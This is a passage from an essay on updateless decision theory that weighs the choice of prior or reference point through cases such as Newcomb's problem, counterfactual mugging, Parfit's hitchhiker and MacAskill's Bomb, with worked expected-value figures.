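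The choice of fallback matters too. In a rough calculation from his 2024 essay, Demski imagines an agent with $500 that will receive up to five requests about the same coin. He sets the fallback at $0 in both worlds and multiplies the agent's final wealth in one by its final wealth in the other. Refusing every time gives 500 × 500 = 250,000. Paying twice gives the highest product, 20,500 × 300 = 6,150,000, so the agent should pay twice and then stop. Paying three times gives slightly less, and paying five times gives zero. But if the fallback is to refuse and keep the $500, the agent in the tails world can only lose by paying, so it should never pay.

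Demski also acknowledges that if two hypotheses have exactly opposite values, the product of gains is no use for finding improvements that would help all the others. Whatever benefits one of the pair harms the other, so their gains can never both be positive. A very broad set of hypotheses will contain many such pairs.

### Using what one knows now

Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* proposes giving up the early prior. Wyeth regards consistency as a useful standard that UDT takes too far. An ordinary Bayesian with a poor prior may eventually correct it through evidence, and people with different reasonable priors tend to converge as they see the same evidence. An updateless agent, however, can keep acting on the mistakes in its original prior forever. If it is also updateless about logic, an early mathematical error may lead it to follow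 a foolish strategy permanently.

After a week of discussions with researchers who work on updateless theories, Wyeth found no agreement about how far back an agent should set its reference point. A point before its creation would leave it with almost no knowledge of the universe. A point after it has learned some basic facts seems safer, but the agent could simply make its commitments then. Wyeth thinks the remaining reason to honour commitments it never made is that it could not have worked out all the useful ones in time.

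Wyeth's alternative is for the agent to choose policies by EDT using everything it currently knows, which again makes the present the reference point. Such an agent does well with predictors it anticipates, and he thinks that is all we can reasonably ask. He admits that it could also go wrong early, because if it can rewrite itself from the moment it exists, it may do so while it still knows almost nothing. The proposal therefore works best for an agent that learns a good deal before it can bind itself, but it gives no reason to expect that order.

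### What learning agents do

In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied agents that learn from rewards how to act when others can predict them. These agents estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. The researchers proved that if such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that an agent following it has no reason to deviate.

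In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking one box, and the transparent box contains 5. An agent that takes one box 90% of the time gets 9 on average when it does so and 14 when it takes both. It therefore learns to take both more often, although this lowers what it gets from either choice. Its overall average falls from 9.5 to 5 as it approaches the only ratifiable policy, always taking both boxes. In other problems, some learners never settle on a policy.

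Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an infra-Bayesian agent, which can keep a set of hypotheses without assigning probabilities among them and picks the policy with the best worst case. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box held $10 or nothing. If the predictor's accuracy is α, taking one box yields 10α dollars on average and taking both yields 11 − 10α, so one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of this threshold. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and a UDT agent with the same information would have chosen the same way.

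A second experiment tested what happens when a prior is wrong. The agents repeatedly chose between two options, and in "risky" worlds the option that usually gave the higher reward occasionally gave a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that had put the risk at 1% suffered this loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution typically left it about 40 points short of the best possible result, while a Bayesian with an accurate prior fell short by less than half a point.

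Neither study shows which prior an agent should use to judge its policies. Bell and colleagues' learners don't compare whole policies by a prior, and what they learn about each action keeps them from the best policy. Aryal and colleagues' agent needs no probability for risky worlds, but its designers had to include those worlds in its set of hypotheses. If nobody had thought of those worlds, the agent would have had no reason to avoid the trap.

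## Objections to keeping commitments one never made

An agent whose reference point leaves out what it has seen can end up choosing something it now knows will turn out worse. This seems backwards, since people usually choose better when they know more. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good offered a proof that an informed decision never has lower expected utility than an uninformed one. Schwarz considers this conclusion clearly false. Predictors provide one kind of exception, because an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay not to look inside them. But that agent wants to avoid learning something, whereas a UDT agent has already learned it and still decides from a less informed perspective.

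### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) presses this objection with a case called Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to see which box you would take, and she put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right. She made only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, your life is happy, and nobody will ever predict your choices again.

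CDT and EDT both recommend Right. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so the box would be empty and you would save $100. He thinks this violates Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that someone who knows for certain what each option will yield should take the best one. He thinks any plausible decision theory should respect this principle. To the objection that a good Bayesian is never certain about the world, he replies that people can be certain of their evidence and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

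Suppose that the predictor forecasts what you would do on seeing a bomb, as in the transparent Newcomb problem. Let ε be her error rate, 10⁻²⁴, and let D be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as this death. Before the forecast, the two policies have these expected costs:

- Take Right on seeing a bomb: 100(1 − ε), or almost exactly $100
- Take Left on seeing a bomb: εD

If there is no bomb, you take Left and pay nothing under either policy. Left is therefore the better policy if D is less than about 10²⁶ dollars, which is far more than all the wealth in the world. Someone who considers this death worse than losing any sum of money should take Right. But anyone who would drive across town to save $100 already accepts a risk of death much larger than one in a trillion trillion.

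If D is below that limit, and each perspective describes the set-up correctly, the reference points give this advice:

| Reference point | Under EDT | Under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | Right | Right |
| First self | Left | Left only if the forecast came later |
| Ur-prior, or an adviser with no evidence | Left | Left only if almost certain that the forecast is still to come |
| Adviser who shares the agent's evidence or knows everything | Right | Right |

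The causal version of the ur-prior must assign a much higher probability to the forecast being still to come here than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose D is $10 million, and the chance of a bomb is 1/2 if the predictor has already made her forecast. A policy of taking Left saves about $100 if the forecast is still to come and costs about $5 million on average if she has already made it. For the policy to be worthwhile, the ur-prior must therefore assign a probability of at least 99.998% to the forecast being still to come, compared with Greene's threshold of about 0.1% for Newcomb's problem.

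### What the odds excuse

If the predictor were perfect, nobody who would take Left could see a bomb, so she must be fallible. Defenders of the Left policy answer that condemning it because of Bomb is like condemning a good gambling strategy because it sometimes loses. If eight billion people with this policy each played once a day for a million years, the chance that any of them ever saw a bomb would be about three in a million, and each would save $100 a day. This is a good defence of the policy, but you choose after seeing the bomb, whereas a gambler bets before she knows the result.

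UDT's recommendation also depends on what is stipulated about the note's writer. An agent choosing a policy before seeing the note cannot assume that the writer is a genuine predictor. Suppose a share f of those who leave such notes are frauds who plant a bomb for everyone, and let D be the dollar cost assigned to burning to death. Taking Right costs $100 whoever wrote the note, while taking Left costs fD on average. If D is $10 million, Left is the better policy only if fewer than one in 100,000 are frauds. An updateless agent with a realistic prior would therefore take Right. MacAskill can avoid this by stipulating a prior that rules out frauds, in which case UDT recommends burning to death.

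You might instead wonder whether you are the simulation. Suppose the simulation also sees a bomb and wants the real person to do well. If you expect to take Left, you should be almost certain that you are the simulation, because the real you would see a bomb only once in a trillion trillion times. Taking Left then looks safe, and it leads the predictor to leave the real box empty. If you expect to take Right, the real you will almost certainly see a bomb too. You are then as likely to be the real person as the simulation, so taking Left looks disastrous. As in the cases that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied, a CDT agent that reasons this way has no reason to change its choice, whichever one it expects to make. MacAskill rules out this response by making you certain that you will burn if you take Left.

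### Blackmail for a dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects to the same kind of advice in a more ordinary setting. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. She is extremely reliable at predicting how people respond, and you are sure that nothing like this will happen to you again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory, you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz answers that you have already received one, so you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

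An updateless agent might not refuse the blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, refusing is the better policy only if a refuser would receive such a threat less than one time in a million, whether because the blackmailer misjudged her or was stubborn. Like MacAskill, Schwarz gets the shocking result only by assuming an almost perfect predictor. He also concedes that the example is a weak objection, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

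Schwarz's other example, Procreation, has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT tells him to have children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents in this case lead much worse lives than CDT agents. That is true of CDT agents whose fathers followed FDT, but if we compare families in which everyone follows the same theory, most childless CDT agents would never have been born.

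Some criticisms of FDT have little to do with the choice of reference point. MacAskill points out that a predictor might know only that you are Scottish and that Scots tend to take one box. Such a predictor doesn't run anything like your algorithm, so on the most natural reading FDT recommends taking both boxes. He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two machines run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours would omit it and omit it wherever ours would show it. Whether it computes the same sums as ours depends on what the sign means to its users. Updateless EDT avoids both problems because it depends only on whether your policy is evidence about the prediction.

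Schwarz thinks a CDT agent can get most of the benefits of FDT if we change what it cares about. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used earlier, suppose that each twin cares about the other's payoff as much as its own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 2. A CDT agent therefore cooperates. Similarly, a proud victim who would rather lose $900 than give in to a blackmailer refuses to pay $100 to avoid $1,000 worth of damage, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. If Schwarz wanted to build an agent that would succeed in a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise. This is sensible advice for a designer, but it doesn't help a selfish hitchhiker who has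 already reached the city decide whether to pay.

### One person, many decision-makers

Time-slice rationality, which Brian Hedden defended in a 2015 work, offers a more systematic reason for such a hitchhiker not to pay. DiGiovanni applies it to updatelessness in three steps:

1. You now and you later are different decision-makers. You mostly share the same values, but you have different evidence, and there is no privileged perspective that both of you must accept.
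2. What your later self should do depends on your earlier self only as it might depend on any other agent with whom it needs to coordinate.
3. Your later self chooses only its own act, not a whole sequence of acts, and it should choose the act that is best from its own perspective.

If this is right, your later self has no duty to avoid a loss that results from both selves' choices. Your earlier self may still bind the later one, or turn down a tempting offer because it foresees what the later self would do next. The earlier self may even have good reason to convince itself that updatelessness is rational. DiGiovanni treats time-slice rationality as a standard for judging choices, and an agent might do better by that standard if it did not believe in it.

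One might object that nobody could act at all unless earlier intentions had some authority, since carrying out any decision takes time. DiGiovanni answers that in ordinary cases either you learn nothing relevant between deciding and acting, or the decision itself sets off the behaviour and leaves nothing more to decide. In the transparent Newcomb problem, by contrast, you see what is in the boxes and then have a choice to make. Although your earlier and later selves both want the million, the later self can't make it more likely that the box is full.

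Time-slice rationality does not require CDT. One of DiGiovanni's readers noted that an agent could judge everything from the present and still take one box in the original Newcomb problem, because it regards its choice as logically connected to the forecast. The view also implies that the woman duplicated by a machine and her duplicate should act the same way, since their pasts have no bearing on what either should do now.

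The argument depends mainly on the third step. Copies in a prisoner's dilemma are different decision-makers, but each can choose as if it were deciding what both do. So one can regard a person's successive selves as separate agents and still think that they should choose by a shared policy. To rule this out, DiGiovanni needs to claim that each agent should judge its acts by its own present evidence, which an updateless theory denies.

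### Why not just pay in the city?

DiGiovanni quotes a challenge from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In the desert, Carlsmith would gladly set up an elaborate bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he failed to pay the driver. He asks why, if he would do that, he shouldn't just pay without the bomb.

Someone who favours paying can point out that the device helps only by making the hitchhiker predictable. A hitchhiker who would pay without the device gets the same ride, and she doesn't have to buy a bomb or lose an arm if the cash machine is broken. By the earlier figures, the device would be worth almost $979,010 to her. It would be strange if she were rationally required to spend that much to force herself to do something she could simply do.

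DiGiovanni compares this to a case involving your mother, who values your survival as much as you do. She finds you safe in the city with the driver, who is frail and harmless and demands that she burn $5. It would be odd to ask why she doesn't just burn it, since that would help no one. In his view, your self in the city is in the same position. Your self in the desert could set up the bomb but could not make the later payment, so it never had the option to "just pay" instead.

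The comparison leaves out the driver's prediction. Suppose the driver had rescued you because she predicted that your mother would burn the $5, and would otherwise have left you to die. If your mother were someone who refuses in such situations, you would probably have died. People who think the hitchhiker should pay will probably think your mother should burn the money too. Those who think the hitchhiker should not pay will say that you are already safe. Once the prediction is included, the example mostly reproduces the disagreement it was meant to settle.

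Both sides agree that it is good for others to be able to predict that one will pay, and that a hitchhiker who can bind herself to paying should do so. The remaining dispute is partly about the word "rational", but it is also about whether a hitchhiker who reaches the city without having bound herself should hand over the money.

### Does the objection beg the question?

Some people object that an agent should do what is reasonable by its current credences. Meacham replies that this begs the question if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility in the standard way. If it means following cohesive decision theory, he adds, the agent is already doing so.

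This shows that the complaint is not a proof, but it is less effective against MacAskill's principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, which is much weaker than the standard theory. For example, someone who always picks the option with the best worst case rejects the standard theory but still takes Right in Bomb, because each option there has only one possible outcome. So people who disagree about how to handle risk can all accept the principle. It does assume that an agent should use what it knows when it chooses, so a defender of UDT can consistently reject it. But many people find it plausible before they have any decision theory to defend.

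Meacham judges a decision rule by how well its advice fits our intuitions, and by that test the Bomb case counts against his theory. He already lists leaving the $1,000 in the transparent boxes as one of the counterintuitive consequences of the theory's evidential version, and Bomb has the same structure but a worse outcome.

The hitchhiker's case supports his theory, and the difference in stakes may explain why people react differently to the two cases. Evaluated using the prior, being someone who pays the driver gains $979,010, and paying costs $1,000. Being someone who takes Left gains $100, and taking it kills you. Under a theory that evaluates choices only by the prior, this difference cannot justify both paying the driver and refusing to burn.

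### Who counts among the rich

Updateless agents can also appeal to the argument from wealth, or "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied for CDT that if a good predictor rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Meacham finds this reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. An EDT agent will respond that an act with such a predictable reward is not irrational. Greene adds that Newcomb's predictor rewards people for taking one box, not for being irrational. He thinks two-boxers should accept that rational agents sometimes do worse.

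Gibbard and Harper also used the transparent boxes to turn the argument from wealth against EDT. Arntzenius's baseball bets are a stronger case, because EDT agents lose money on them while CDT agents gain. Both examples were meant to discredit the argument, but an updateless agent does well in both, leaving the $1,000 in the first and betting on the Yankees in the second. The baseball case allows only two policies, always betting on the Yankees and always betting on the Red Sox. It excludes agents who switch teams depending on what the predictor tells them, because for some result of the game she could not tell them anything true.

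Whether updateless agents are richer still depends on whom we compare:

| Case | Among agents with the same options and evidence | Among all who enter the game |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent boxes, million in view | two-boxers are $1,000 richer | one-boxers average $979,010 more |
| Counterfactual mugging, after tails | refusers are $100 richer | payers average $4,950 more |
| Bomb | those who take Right survive | those who take Left save almost $100 on average |

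Schwarz uses the middle column when he says that CDT agents fare better once they face blackmail or see the million, while Yudkowsky and Soares use the last column. Schwarz agrees that the wider comparison makes sense for an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but notes that the answer would change if someone were set on punishing FDT agents.

Greene compares decision theories to medical treatments, which supports varying the agent's theory and not just the act. If we vary only the act, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more in both versions of Newcomb's problem. If we vary the theory, theories that recommend one box do better in both. Greene prefers to vary the theory because, once we have removed differences in ability, beliefs and luck, it would be odd if being rational still held people back. He gives agents accurate beliefs and unlimited powers of calculation. He also requires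 that an agent's theory affect rewards only through what it leads the agent to do, which excludes Schwarz's punisher. We learn nothing about CDT if a demon kills CDT agents, just as we learn nothing about a flu treatment if someone poisons every patient who receives it.

Requiring experiments to be fair does not exclude the second predictor in Newcomb's Revenge, who responds only to how agents behave but still leaves committed one-boxers poorer. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair experiment.

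The experiments in Greene's causal test begin only when an agent could first adopt a decision theory. Under this test, Schwarz's unhappy man therefore has no reason to have children for the sake of having been born, and you have no reason to take Left if MacAskill's long-dead predictor made her forecast before your birth.

Greene allows chances to be hypothetical frequencies, which raises the same difficulty as Demski's sequences of tosses. In the counterfactual mugging, agents who pay always lose if every trial repeats Nesov's toss exactly, but gain on average if the tosses vary. Deciding which tosses to include amounts to choosing a prior, so the argument from success cannot justify that choice.

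### Rational to commit, irrational to pay

One compromise is that it is rational to become someone who pays the driver, but not rational to pay. MacAskill supplies some of the distinctions behind this view. We can evaluate motives, dispositions and rules as well as acts, and we can distinguish the standard for success from the best way to achieve it. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she will play better if she follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to evaluate acts, agents or decision procedures, and thinks their claims about success depend on which they mean.

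The compromise explains why people feel pulled both ways about the hitchhiker. But if she accepts it and reconsiders at the cash machine, she will conclude that she should keep her money. Unless her disposition to pay is strong enough to override that conclusion, the driver will foresee that she won't pay, and will leave her behind. This does not make the view false. MacAskill observes that learning that utilitarianism is true might lead some people to act worse by its own standard. Similarly, a theory of rational acts could be true but bad for a hitchhiker to think about.

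The compromise also does not support commitments that an agent never made. If an agent was already disposed to pay when the mugger made her prediction, we can say that the disposition was a good one to have. But the compromise gives an agent that never had this disposition no reason to acquire it after the coin has landed tails. Under UDT, both agents should pay. In this respect UDT resembles rule-consequentialism, which evaluates rules by their consequences and acts by whether they conform to the best rules. Both views face the familiar objection that it makes little sense to follow a rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good.

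### Giving the other branch less weight

An agent could also defer to the earlier perspective only in part. In the counterfactual mugging, suppose it counts money in the heads branch at a fraction w of its full value. If the coin is fair and the prize is R, paying $100 on tails is worth

0.5wR − 0.5 × 100

which is positive when wR is more than 100. At w = 1 this is what UDT recommends, and at w = 0 the agent ignores the heads branch, as it would after updating.

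| Prize on heads | Value of paying at w = 1 | Value of paying at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | $2,450 |
| $101 | $0.50 | −$24.75 |

At w = 0.5 the agent gives up $100 for a counterfactual $10,000 but not for a counterfactual $101. This seems reasonable to anyone who would pay Nesov's predictor but thinks it absurd to lose $100 for an average gain of 50 cents.

Discounting a branch causes a problem when the agent's policy affects which branch occurs. In Bomb, the Left policy loses nothing in the branch without a bomb. If we count only losses, w makes no difference, and you should take Left even at w = 0. But suppose we value being alive at $10 million and being dead at zero. The Left policy is then worth about w × $10 million and the Right policy $10 million less $100, so you should take Right unless w is above 0.99999. The recommendation therefore depends on which outcome we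 set as zero, a choice that makes no difference in ordinary expected utility theory.

The agent can avoid this by taking a weighted average of a policy's value under the prior (weight w) and under its present credences (weight 1 − w). At w = 0.5, it still pays for the chance of $10,000 but refuses to pay for a chance of $101. It pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the expected gain from paying under the prior, $979,010, outweighs the $1,000 it would save by refusing. In Bomb, it takes Right if death is as bad as losing $10 million. Many people would be happy with all of these verdicts.

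Such an agent would still want to bind itself in some cases. If the prize is $150, a policy of paying is worth $25 before the toss, but the agent will refuse to pay after seeing tails. It would therefore spend up to $25 beforehand to bind itself to paying, whereas a UDT agent with the same prior would not need to bind itself.

A compromise that averages the prior and updated evaluations, with weight w, must choose w as well as a prior, and nothing in the counterfactual mugging distinguishes the two choices. Averaging at w = 0.5 leads to the same decisions as deferring completely to a prior of 1/4 for heads. Someone who prefers this compromise has to explain why heads should count for 1/4, just as a UDT agent has to explain why it should count for 1/2.
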